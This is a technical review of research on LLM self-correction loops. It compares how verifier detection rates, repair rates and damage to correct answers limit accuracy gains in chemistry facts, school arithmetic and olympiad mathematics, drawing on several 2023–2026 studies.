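Two 2026 studies measured detection and repair separately in loops that revise an answer, and reached opposite conclusions about which step limits the result. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat and colleagues checked models' claims about chemicals against databases and found that detection was the limit. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, checked school arithmetic without an outside source of answers and found that the limit was repair. Both use nearly the same accounting as the one-round formula, so their rates fit in one table.

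| | Molecular formulas | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that are wrong | 22% | 72% |
| Wrong answers that the verifier flags | 82% | 50% |
| Flagged wrong answers that the model repairs | 97% | 12% |
| Answers still wrong after one round, by the formula | 4.5% | 72% |
| The same with perfect repair | 4.0% | 40% |
| The same with perfect detection and no false alarms | 0.7% | 63% |

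The last two rows are estimates of what would happen if one part of the loop improved and the other rates stayed as measured. With formulas, the models already fixed nearly every error that reached them, so perfect repair would add almost nothing. In arithmetic, perfect detection would still leave most answers wrong.

### A verifier that supplies the correct value

Polat and colleagues gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, 528 prompts about molecules and crystals. The compounds ranged from famous to obscure, and 96 of the 98 wrong formulas concerned the two rarest of four groups. The verifier is a program, with no language model involved in the verdict, and it works in three steps:

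1. It uses text patterns to pull each checkable claim out of the answer, such as the molecular formula of ampicillin.
2. It checks that the claim is well formed, looks the compound up in a database such as PubChem, and compares numerical properties with published tables.
3. If a check fails, it retrieves the correct value, called the reference value, and adds it to the prompt, and the model answers again. If every check passes, the answer stands.

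The error identity in the study is the one-round formula written for mistakes instead of correct answers:

error after correction = (1 − a)(1 − rq) + afd

For molecular formulas, the damage term, afd, was close to zero, and the observed error rate fell from 22% to 4%. Across the different kinds of claim, the verifier flagged 19% to 94% of the wrong claims, and models repaired 80% to 97% of those flagged. Polat and colleagues therefore call the problem detection-limited.

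The verifier achieved this even though only 51% of the formulas it flagged in the models' stored first answers were wrong. Across 444 pairs of prompt and model, correction still fixed 86 formulas and broke only 6. The reference value probably explains why correction broke so few, because a model that had already written the correct formula would usually find the same formula in the new prompt.

The models mainly had to copy a value, so the 97% repair rate doesn't show that they were good at reasoning about their errors. Polat and colleagues also tried putting the database's answer in every prompt from the start. When the prompt didn't specify the form of the answer, only 0.3% of the formulas that models stated were wrong, but in 42% of cases they stated no formula that the scoring program could read. This approach also took 3.2 times as many retrievals as looking up only flagged claims.

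Without the database, the same models improved their answers little. In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions about its own claims, answers them separately and then revises the draft. The method took four model calls per answer and lowered the error rate on formulas only from 21.7% to 18.8%. On space groups, which classify the symmetry of crystals, the error rate rose from 5.8% to 6.0%.

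### A second detector without a reference value

Formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, was harder to check. On stored answers, the database verifier caught only 31% of wrong values. Polat and colleagues added a second detector that samples eight answers to the same question and flags the claim if the answers disagree too much. It ran only on claims the database verifier had not flagged, and together the two caught about 94% of the wrong values.

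Polat and colleagues report no gain in accuracy from this large rise in detection. The second detector can flag a model's value as uncertain, but it has no correct value to put in the prompt. Only 28% of its flags were on wrong claims. They list a full accuracy test of the combined detector as future work, so the exception is suggestive and not a controlled result. It still shows why the detection rate for one kind of flag does not predict the benefit of another kind.

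Even a flag with a reference value helps only if it concerns something that affects the final answer. The researchers wrote 52 tasks whose final answer depends on a checkable fact, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula. Correcting only the facts changed accuracy from 83% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain. Of 205 flags they audited, 203 were irrelevant to the final answer, and the rewriting made 8% of the previously correct answers wrong. They then added a program that calculated the final quantity from the verified fact and gave the result to the model when it differed from the model's answer. Accuracy rose to 90%, although the net gain came entirely from Qwen3-235B, the model with the most errors in the main test.

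The reference data can also be wrong. On a set of physical constants, the two strongest models answered everything correctly at first, but their accuracy fell a few points after correction. Updating one outdated convention in the reference data eliminated the drop.

### A wrong plan carried out correctly

Hegde's loop had no database. The generator was LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small open model from 2023, with its weights frozen. It answered 367 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions (27.8%) correctly on the first attempt.

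The verifier was a program that checked the model's worked solution, which Hegde calls a trace. Algebra software checked each equation. Other tests checked whether the trace used the numbers in the question, whether each step relied on values already given or calculated, and whether the trace included a calculation of the quantity asked for. A classifier, trained on labelled traces from other questions, used these signals and the wording to estimate the probability that the answer was wrong.

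Given a random pair of traces, one wrong and one correct, the classifier rated the wrong one as more likely to be wrong 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hegde attributes this limit to the traces. Of 1,068 failures on training questions, 67% contained no false equation. The two most common types of failure, carrying out a wrong plan correctly and solving a misread question correctly, together made up 47.5%.

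One test question shows what this looks like. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18. The model wrote:

- 16 × 3 = 48
- 48 − 3 = 45
- 45 − 4 = 41
- 2 × 41 = 82

All four equations are true, and the trace uses every number in the question and ends with an amount of money, as required. The mistake is multiplying the eggs by the number eaten, and checking the arithmetic doesn't reveal it. The classifier put the probability of error at 58%, below the 68% needed for a flag, so the loop kept the answer of $82. On the test questions, the classifier flagged only 12% of wrong-plan traces, compared with 18% of correct traces.

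To catch such errors, Hegde added a perturbation probe. A program replaces the numbers in the trace with variables, changes one number in the question and calculates the answer the same method would now give. It then asks the model the changed question. The trace is supported if the model's answer matches the calculated one and refuted if it doesn't.

| Question | The trace's method gives | The model answers | Correct answer |
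|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 82 | 18 |
| Price raised to $5 | 205 | 450 | 45 |
| Eggs raised to 32 | 178 | 72 | 50 |

Both changes refute the egg trace, although the model also got the changed questions wrong. Such errors limit the probe. On the 847 questions where Hegde could evaluate it, the probe refuted 81% of wrong-plan and misread-question failures, but also 46% of correct traces. A supporting result was more useful, because 61% of supported traces were correct, compared with 32% of all traces on those questions. The probe also misses a wrong plan if the model applies the same plan to the changed question.

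### When a flagged answer is worth retrying

The probe found errors that the first verifier could not, but neither improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, however it was used. To explain this, Hegde calculates how precise a verifier must be before retrying flagged answers helps. Suppose the verifier flags N answers, a share π of which are wrong, and the loop replaces every flagged answer with a new one.

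1. Of the πN wrong answers, the retry repairs a share q, which gains πNq correct answers.
2. Of the (1 − π)N correct answers, the retry spoils a share d, which loses (1 − π)Nd.
3. The net change is N[πq − (1 − π)d].
4. This is positive only if πq is greater than (1 − π)d, which rearranges to π > d/(q + d).

The right-hand side is the *break-even precision*, the same threshold that follows from the one-round formula. Hegde writes it as D/(R + D), where R is the repair rate and D is the damage rate. The threshold therefore depends only on how the retry performs. First-attempt accuracy and the detection rate affect how many answers the verifier flags and how precise the flags are, but they don't change the threshold.

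On the test questions, the verifier flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 correct, a precision of 87.6%. Retries repaired 58 of the wrong answers (12.3%) and spoiled 50 of the correct ones (74.6%), for a net gain of 8 questions. At those rates, retries needed a precision of 85.9% to break even, so the verifier was only just precise enough for them to help. Letting the probe help choose between the old and new answers raised the net gain to 15 questions, which could still be due to chance.

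The damage rate is close to the model's overall error rate of 72%, so the model apparently kept almost nothing of a correct answer when it retried, and solved the question from scratch.

Hegde then uses the formula to estimate what other improvements would bring, with the same 540 retries unless stated otherwise.

| Change to the loop | Net gain (questions) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None, as measured | 8 | 0.6 |
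| Retries never spoil a correct answer | 58 | 4.4 |
| Perfect detector | 66 | 5.0 |
| Repair rate doubled to 24.5% | 66 | 5.0 |
| Repair rate raised to 50% | 187 | 14.1 |
| Perfect detector that can flag all 952 errors | 117 | 8.9 |

The perfect detector's advantage comes mostly from preserving correct answers. It would keep the 50 correct answers that retries spoiled and use the 67 wasted retries on wrong answers, fixing about 8 more. A simpler rule for when to keep the first answer would provide most of this benefit.

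At the measured rates, raising either precision or repair by one point would yield about 4.7 more correct answers. Precision can rise by only another 12.4 points, while repair can rise by 87.7, so Hegde concludes that repair is the open problem. The estimates don't account for what either improvement would require, and they assume that the model would repair newly detected errors as often as the ones it already receives.

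*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold in terms of the probability that the current answer is correct. Another round helps only while that probability is below q/(q + d), which is one minus the break-even precision. The paper's measurements show how much the retry itself can change the break-even precision. In a favourable setting on GSM8K, the equivalent break-even precision was about 5%, and five compulsory rounds of revision raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%. With deliberately mismatched revision prompts, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 11.6% over five rounds, and the highest break-even precision plotted for such a stress setting is about 71%.

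Wu and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from 72.7% to 9.7% in a setting with a much stronger verifier, and conclude that a good verifier cannot eliminate repair damage. But this loop revised every answer for five rounds whatever the verdict, so the verifier could not prevent the damage. Their stopping rule, which did use the verdicts, kept accuracy at 72.2% in the 70.0% case, far better than compulsory revision but not clearly better than keeping the first answers.

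The verifier can be much less precise when the reviser is cautious. In financial question answering, *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) reports that revising flagged drafts fixed 20.3% of the requirements they had missed and broke 5.3% of those they had met. By Hegde's formula, the break-even precision is about 21%.

### A flag with the answer attached

Hegde's retry included worked examples chosen to suit the type of error in the first attempt. Knowing the error type gave only a small advantage, even on the 1,068 training failures, where the diagnosis was nearly always right. Retries with this help repaired 18.5% of those errors, compared with 15.1% without it. On the test questions, the diagnosis was right only 59% of the time.

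Only a third of the failed traces contained a false equation, and in about half of those it was the first step. So at most 16% of failures had a correct beginning followed by an identifiable error that a reviser could fix. In the rest, the model had to solve the whole problem again after just failing it.

This explains much of the contrast between the two studies. When a model states the wrong formula for a compound, the database can supply the correct one, and a single substitution fixes the error. The egg trace contains no single false value to replace. To supply the correct answer, a verifier would have to solve the problem itself and find that Janet sells nine eggs, which would make it a second generator.

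Part of what Polat and colleagues credit to better detection similarly comes from knowledge that the generator lacked. Their verifier uses a database that both shows whether an answer is wrong and contains a better one. An equally accurate verifier without reference values would keep the 82% detection rate but probably lose most of the 97% repair rate. On formation energy, only 28% of the second detector's flags fell on wrong claims, so retries without a reference value would improve accuracy only if they repaired wrong values at more than 2.6 times the rate at which they spoiled correct ones.

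Feedback can also contain part of an answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the verdicts perfectly accurate and varied only the information that came with them. Models had up to ten chances to correct each wrong answer. In one condition, they learned only that the answer was wrong. In another, they also received feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which had seen the correct answer and, where one existed, a full worked solution. A filter hid the final answer in that feedback. On AIME 2024, Llama-4-Maverick reached a final accuracy of 73.3% with this feedback, 26.7 points higher than with the verdict alone. Because the verdicts were equally accurate, the difference must come from the extra information, apart from any effect of chance on a test of 30 problems. Every model still finished below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback.

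In an example from company accounts, the verifier's feedback comes closer to giving the model the answer. In *VeriFin*, Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) built a verifier that looks up the figures in a company's official filing, finds the right formula from a separate source, and checks the model's result with a logic solver. When it rejects a result, it can report the filed figures and formula that the result contradicts, and whether the result is too high or too low. On one set of filings, a single generic retry repaired 6.5% to 26% of rejected wrong answers, depending on the model, while a single retry with this diagnosis repaired 40% to 57%. Hall and colleagues warn that the two conditions covered different subsets of errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

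A diagnosis may not help if it leaves out the content the model is missing. In formal theorem proving, *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) reports that Qwen solved 40 of 167 problems when it saw its failed proof with a correct error message, and 45 when it simply tried again.

### How far the arithmetic result applies

The two studies differ in their models and tasks as well as in the content of the flag. Polat and colleagues used models from 2025 and 2026 and asked mostly for single facts, while Hegde used a weak 2023 model on multi-step problems. Comparing the studies therefore cannot show how much of the gap in repair comes from the reference value. The chemistry study itself provides better evidence, because the same models barely improved when they checked themselves without a database.

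Hegde recognizes that the generator's weakness limits the findings. The accounting holds for any model, but the repair rate, the damage rate and the conclusion that repair is the bottleneck may not carry over. *EffGen* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a later model of about the same size, at 90.75% on GSM8K without added tools. Hegde estimates that LLaMA-2 would reach only 36.7% even with a perfect detector and unlimited retries. The prompts differed, but no plausible difference in prompting would explain a 54-point gap. A better generator would be the obvious improvement for anyone still using the older model.

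A stronger generator would also change the verifier's task. If Hegde's verifier still caught half of the wrong answers and flagged 18% of the correct ones, but the generator was right 91% of the time, only about 22% of the verifier's flags would fall on wrong answers, far below the 85.9% needed with LLaMA-2's retries. The stronger model would presumably spoil fewer correct answers on a retry, which would reduce the percentage needed, so a developer would have to measure all the rates again.

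The point about wrong plans is more likely to still hold for newer models, because they also make mistakes when their arithmetic is correct. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems as realistic stories and tested 61 models, including GPT-5. In about 80% of the failures they analysed, the model had set up the wrong mathematical problem. The stories were designed to make this step harder, so the share would be lower on ordinary problems. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes 23.2% of current models' reasoning errors to slips in arithmetic and algebra. Other frequent causes include misread questions and faulty logic.

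Such errors are not necessarily hard to repair. A strong model that misreads a question once may read it correctly on the next attempt, which LLaMA-2 seldom did. Hegde advises developers to count how many of their model's failures contain a false equation, and note where the first one occurs, before they build a repair step. This requires no retries.

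## Changing only the reviewer: finding errors and fixing them

Hegde's advice to look for the first false equation assumes that someone can find it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and fixing errors separately and concluded that finding them was the main bottleneck. Later experiments changed only the reviewer and kept the same model for answering and revising, and their results are more mixed.

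### Finding the first wrong step

Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of task, including sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, and closing brackets in the right order. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each solution, except in the bracket task, where a program did most of the marking. Five models then had to identify the first wrong step or say there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct. The annotators had no expertise in the tasks but almost always agreed with one another, so the mistakes were not obscure.

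To test error fixing, the researchers gave the loop the marked location of the mistake. The loop kept the steps before the mistake, had PaLM 2 write a different version of the wrong step, and let it continue from there. As a control, the researchers restarted other runs from a random step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location (%) | Wrong answers fixed, random location (%) | Correct answers spoiled, true location (%) |
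|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Closing brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Restarting from the true location of the error fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many answers as restarting from a random one, which is good evidence that finding the error matters. But even with the true location, PaLM 2's single attempt at repair failed on 56% to 82% of the wrong answers, so finding the error was not enough to fix most of them.

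A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the correct answer. In one word-sorting solution, PaLM 2 dropped "hypochlorite" from its list at the fourth step but included it again in the final answer, which was correct. The loop reworked solutions like this one too, so it made some correct answers wrong even though it had perfect information about where the mistakes were. On the object-tracking task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the procedure would raise accuracy to 68.6% for a model that starts at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% for one that starts at 99%. The rates at which correct answers became wrong are rough, because most tasks had only 45 correct answers.

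By simulating error-finders of different quality, Tyen and colleagues estimated that on most tasks the gains exceed the losses once the finder is right about 60% to 70% of the time. For each task, a small classifier they trained on the other tasks was right only 6% to 38% of the time. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) repeated the error-finding test with models trained to reason at length. OpenAI's o3 scored 64% on word sorting and 83% to 92% on the other four tasks, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4. The 2023 result therefore no longer describes the strongest models on these tasks. However, o3 was checking the work of PaLM 2, a much weaker model, so its scores do not show how well it finds its own mistakes.

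### Models that locate their own errors

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models look for the first mistake in their own solutions. Each model wrote one step per paragraph so it could later refer to a step by number. When the verifier rejected an answer, the model picked the step it judged to be the first wrong one, and the loop deleted that step and everything after it. The model then continued from the remaining steps. The loop ran for up to ten rounds.

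The researchers ran the loop on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense, first with oracle verdicts and then with each model's own. Each model judged its solution by answering separate questions about it, as in Chain-of-Verification. Another version also passed the model's explanations of what was wrong to the next attempt. The table shows six of the models, and its first two columns describe their verdicts on first answers.

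| Model | Detection rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Gain with oracle verdicts (points) | Gain with own verdicts (points) | Gain with own verdicts and feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76 | 32 | 30.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 70B | 43 | 7 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 35 | 10 | 16.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 46 | 8 | 14.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79 | 9 | 21.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
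| GPT-OSS 120B | 85 | 4 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 22.2 |

For the Llama and Qwen models, most of the gain disappeared when they had to judge their own answers. Samanta and colleagues conclude that self-verification is still the bottleneck. The oracle gains exaggerate this bottleneck, because three of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice and ten rounds are enough to find the right option by elimination. The gains were still substantial on AIME, which has no options to eliminate. Llama 8B rose from 9% to 25% and GPT-OSS 120B from 32% to 59%. The researchers did not test fresh answers under the same oracle, so some of that improvement may come simply from having more attempts.

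Passing on GPT-OSS 120B's explanations nearly doubled the gain, which then exceeded the gain from perfect verdicts without explanations. This may be partly because the checking step solved the problem again. The researchers had switched off the model's hidden reasoning while it wrote solutions, and its first solutions averaged about 530 tokens (word fragments), while its checks averaged about 10,200 per problem. An explanation that long can contain a better solution than the one under review, which would make the verifier partly a second generator.

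Two other findings explain what limits the loop. When the model restarted from before its first mistake, it reached a correct answer 2.7 times as often as when it left the mistake in place. Three Claude models identified where the first mistakes were, since nobody had marked them by hand. The false-alarm rate also rose sharply over successive rounds, partly because of a selection effect. An answer leaves the loop once the model accepts it, so the correct answers still in the loop are ones the model has already misjudged.

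### Varying the verifier and the reviser together

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) changed both the verifier and the reviser in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, so their results show how the value of each depends on the other.

The researchers trained the reviser on the small model's own output. The model criticized its wrong solutions with a correct solution in view, and the researchers kept only the critiques that led it to a correct revision. After training, the reviser had to write its critique and revision without seeing a correct solution. The table shows results for Google's Gemma-7B on GSM8K, where 36.3% of its first answers were correct.

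| Source of the verdict | Final accuracy with ordinary reviser (%) | Final accuracy with trained reviser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 36.3 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4 | – | 42.5 |
| Answer key | 37.7 | 47.4 |

Perfect verdicts alone added 1.4 points, and training the reviser while Gemma still judged its own work added 0.4, but the two together added 11.1. (Gemma's own verdicts came from a prompt in the first column and a trained classifier in the second, so the difference across the top row may not come only from training the reviser.) The one-round formula predicts this pattern because it multiplies detection by repair. With perfect verdicts, the ordinary reviser repaired 2.1% of Gemma's wrong answers and the trained one 17.4%.

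Zhang and colleagues conclude that the verifier, not the reviser, is largely the bottleneck. That fits the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column even a perfect verifier barely helped. They also found that extra training data improved the reviser's results only when the verdicts came from GPT-4 or the answer key. A developer who tested only a better verifier or only a better-trained reviser could easily have concluded that the change was not worth making.

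The setup in the GPT-4 row is useful as an experiment but not as a design, because GPT-4 alone scored far higher on GSM8K in Madaan and colleagues' tests.

### One model, three reviewers

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answer 100 olympiad problems once each, and it got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged those answers: Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Whenever a reviewer rejected an answer, Gemini saw its solution and the reviewer's critique and revised once, and Tanveer recorded the outcome. Because all three reviewers judged the same first answers, luck in the first attempt cannot explain any difference between the reviewers.

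| | Gemini (self-review) | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
| Correct answers rejected (of 52) | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Precision of rejection | 69% | 96% | 2 of 2 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Self-review caught the most errors but gained only 6 points, which could be chance. Review by gpt-oss-20b caught far fewer errors but gained 12 points, which is very unlikely to be chance, and it spoiled no correct answers. Llama accepted nearly everything and changed no final answers, although its reviews doubled token use. One of its reviews praised a solution that gave 6 as the answer when the correct answer was 133.

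The outcomes of the rejections show where the self-reviewer's advantage in detection went.

| What happened after a rejection | Gemini (self-review) | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became correct | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer became a different wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct answer became wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer stayed the same | 15 | 1 | 0 |
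| Total rejections | 59 | 28 | 2 |

### Critiques that had no effect

The self-reviewer rejected 18 correct answers, but only three became wrong, because Gemini gave the same answer again in the other 15 cases. Counting only the final answers would therefore miss most of the mistaken rejections. On one geometry problem, Gemini had correctly answered 17. The self-reviewer objected that some of the circles in the problem must coincide, citing a theorem about triangles, and Gemini changed its answer to 7.

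The low damage rate therefore came from Gemini rarely changing its answers, not from good reviewing. If all 18 false rejections had led to wrong answers, the loop would have lowered accuracy from 52% to 43%. Replacing Gemini with a reviser that follows critiques more often could turn more of these false rejections into wrong answers, even with the same reviewer. The unchanged answers do not show whether Gemini missed the critiques or evaluated and rejected them.

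The same reluctance can also waste good critiques. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 4,181 olympiad problems, using gpt-oss-120b in every role. In one design, a planner, solver and reviewer worked in sequence. In the other, three copies of the model discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission.

| | Separate reviewer | Group discussion |
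|---|---|---|
| Precision of the reviewer's warnings | 86% | 64% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Falsely flagged correct answers left unchanged | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was more precise, but its useful critiques usually had no effect. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique made the results worse. Useful critiques then changed the next answer only 17.5% of the time, and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. The solver could satisfy the instruction by mentioning the critique and keeping its answer.

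Uptake is unlikely to explain the whole difference in accuracy, because the discussion design also used about 50% more tokens and its approval rule encourages changes to the shared answer. Even so, the results are strong evidence against choosing a reviewer by precision alone. They also show that a reviser's reluctance can help as well as hurt, since the design that ignored more good advice also ignored more bad advice.

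### When most changed answers are wrong

A reviser that acts on a critique may still produce another wrong answer. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, examined 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, covering self-correction and debates between copies of a model. In every combination, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. They argue that more agents or more rounds cannot improve expected accuracy unless that share falls.

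They count a detection whenever the answer changes, whatever the reason, and acknowledge that this cannot separate a deliberate correction from a fresh attempt or a change of format. A model that identifies an error but keeps its answer counts as having detected nothing. By the same measure, 26 of the 35 answers that Gemini changed after self-review were wrong (74%), compared with 12 of the 24 it changed after review by gpt-oss-20b (50%). The rate for the same model differed considerably between the two reviewers, so it is not simply a fixed property of revision.

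A high failure rate among changed answers also doesn't justify the argument against extra rounds, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. A loop that changed ten wrong answers and got one right would have a 90% failure rate but still gain a point on a 100-question test. In the study's own debates on AIME problems, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

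The published figures don't make clear how often self-correction fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones. Nilayam and colleagues state that fewer than 2% of changes started from a correct answer. But after self-correction on GPQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, even though about a third of its changed answers were correct. Accuracy could hardly have fallen unless the model had also spoiled many correct answers. The range of 53% to 94% therefore probably includes both failed repairs and spoiled correct answers, so subtracting it from 100% would not reliably give the repair rate.

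Their results are more informative about how readily different models change an answer. In debates on hard problems from MATH, GPT-4.1 changed its answer 9.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 1.3%, although their first answers were about equally accurate. The same reviewer could therefore affect the two models quite differently.

### What an accurate verifier is

Overall accuracy would have been a poor way to choose between Tanveer's reviewers. The self-reviewer gave the right verdict on 75 of the 100 answers and gpt-oss-20b on 78, yet using gpt-oss-20b gained twice as many points. The F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, even ranks the worse reviewer higher, with 0.77 for self-review and 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b.

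Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme case. They started with a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B that scored 42.7% on GSM8K and paired several verifiers with the same kind of trained reviser. GPT-3.5 had a higher F1 score than LLaMA's own verifier (59.7 against 47.3), but using its verdicts lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, while using the LLaMA verifier's raised it by 0.1. The LLaMA verifier rejected an answer only when its confidence exceeded a threshold chosen to maximize final accuracy on practice questions, whereas GPT-3.5 had no such threshold.

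In Tanveer's experiment, precision mattered more than the number of errors caught, but it explains only part of the difference between the reviewers. Without any false rejections, self-review would have kept the three correct answers it spoiled and finished at 61%, still 3 points behind gpt-oss-20b. The other 3 points came from repair, since Gemini fixed 44% of the wrong answers that gpt-oss-20b rejected but only 22% of those it rejected itself. If self-review's critiques had also led to a 44% repair rate, it would have finished at about 67%, ahead of gpt-oss-20b even with its false rejections, because it caught more errors.

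This estimate assumes, perhaps too generously, that the extra errors were as easy to fix as the others. Still, the self-reviewer missed only seven wrong answers, so it also caught at least 20 of the 27 that gpt-oss-20b rejected. The evidence is too limited to support the claim in Tanveer's title that the reviewer's ability doesn't affect repair. Of the answers that Gemini changed, 50% became correct after review by gpt-oss-20b and 26% after self-review, but Tanveer describes the comparison as too small to settle the question.

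The precision a reviewer needs also depends on the reviser. At the rates Tanveer measured, self-review broke even at a precision of about 43%, so the self-reviewer's 69% was enough for a small gain. If Gemini had made every correct answer that the self-reviewer rejected wrong, the break-even precision would have been about 82%, and the same verdicts would have made the results worse.

These figures all come from one model answering 100 problems with numerical answers, with one round of revision. The 6-point difference in final accuracy between the two better reviewers could be due to chance. Rate limits cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted those as acceptances, so its true detection rate was probably higher than 56%.

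The reviewers also differed in more than one way. Because gpt-oss-20b comes from another model family, it may have missed different errors than Gemini did, as cross-family verifiers did when choosing among samples. It may also have been better than Gemini at these problems, but Tanveer reports no solo score for it that would settle this. If it was better, some of its critiques may have helped by supplying a better solution, as Llama's worked solutions did for Mistral in Reitich's test.

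Finally, Tanveer did not compare review with extra sampling. Per problem, the loop with gpt-oss-20b used about as many tokens as five of Gemini's first answers, and the self-review loop used about as many as three. A majority vote among five or three first answers, respectively, would have been a natural control.

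## Hard mathematics: training the verifier, training the generator or using a larger one

Tanveer used a different model as the verifier, but developers can also train a verifier. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a verifier, trained a generator and compared the results with larger models. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and used mathematics problems that it rarely or never solved.

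### A verifier that learns from a better-informed copy

An answer key shows whether a solution is wrong but not where it went wrong, so it can teach a verifier to give correct verdicts but not useful feedback. Wu and Raghunathan get around this by using the model as its own teacher. A model that cannot find a flaw unaided can often find it with a correct solution in view, because it then only has to compare the two. Their method, self-trained verification, has four steps:

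1. The generator writes solutions to the training problems.
2. A student verifier, which sees only the problem and the solution, writes a verdict and feedback.
3. A teacher, which is the same model with the reference solution added to its prompt, calculates how likely it would be to write each word of the student's text, and which words it would prefer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts.

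After training, the student works without reference solutions. Two simpler methods did much worse. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped marginally, and training it to copy the teacher's written feedback did not help. The researchers suggest that copying failed because the verifier never practised continuing from its own imperfect wording.

In one test problem, a sequence starts with the numbers from 1 to 2,020, and every later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The task is to find the limit, rounded down. The generator averaged the first 2,020 terms and answered 1,010. The correct answer is 1,347, because the later starting terms stay in the running average longer and so count for more. The untrained verifier accepted 1,010. The trained one rejected it for the correct reason, that the limit is not the average of the first 2,020 terms.

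The trained verifier's feedback could still be muddled. On a problem about a slow watch, it correctly rejected an answer, but its feedback gave 140 hours as both the solution's wrong value for the elapsed time and the correct value.

### A trained verifier against a larger generator

Wu and Raghunathan sorted problems by how often Qwen3-8B solved them in 32 tries. It solved the "Hard" ones less than 20% of the time and the "Hardest" ones never. They used about 150 mathematics problems from each group. They sorted questions from SciKnowEval, a science benchmark, in the same way. The loop allowed up to 20 rounds of revision.

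| Accuracy (%) | Mathematics, Hardest | Mathematics, Hard | Science, Hardest | Science, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one answer | – | – | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B in the loop, untrained verifier | – | 20.6 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B in the loop, trained verifier | 5.5 | 27.4 | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, one answer | 2.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, one answer | – | – | 8.0 | 23.6 |
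| Qwen3-8B after further training as a generator, one answer | 10.8 | 37.2 | – | – |

With the trained verifier, the small model beat Qwen3-32B on all four groups and Qwen3-235B on both science groups. The researchers conclude that a good verifier can improve results more than a much stronger generator.

The comparison does not control for compute. Each larger model gave one answer, while the loop could write up to 21 solutions and 20 reviews. If the loop ran to its limit, writing the solutions alone would take as much computation as about five answers from Qwen3-32B, or seven from Qwen3-235B, which uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each word. The loop often uses less because it stops when the verifier accepts a solution. Still, a fair test would have let the larger models make several attempts and choose among them, or given them a verifier too.

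Part of the lead also came from the loop rather than from training the verifier. On the Hard mathematics problems, the small model with an untrained verifier already scored nearly 3 points more than Qwen3-32B, and training the verifier added almost 7 more.

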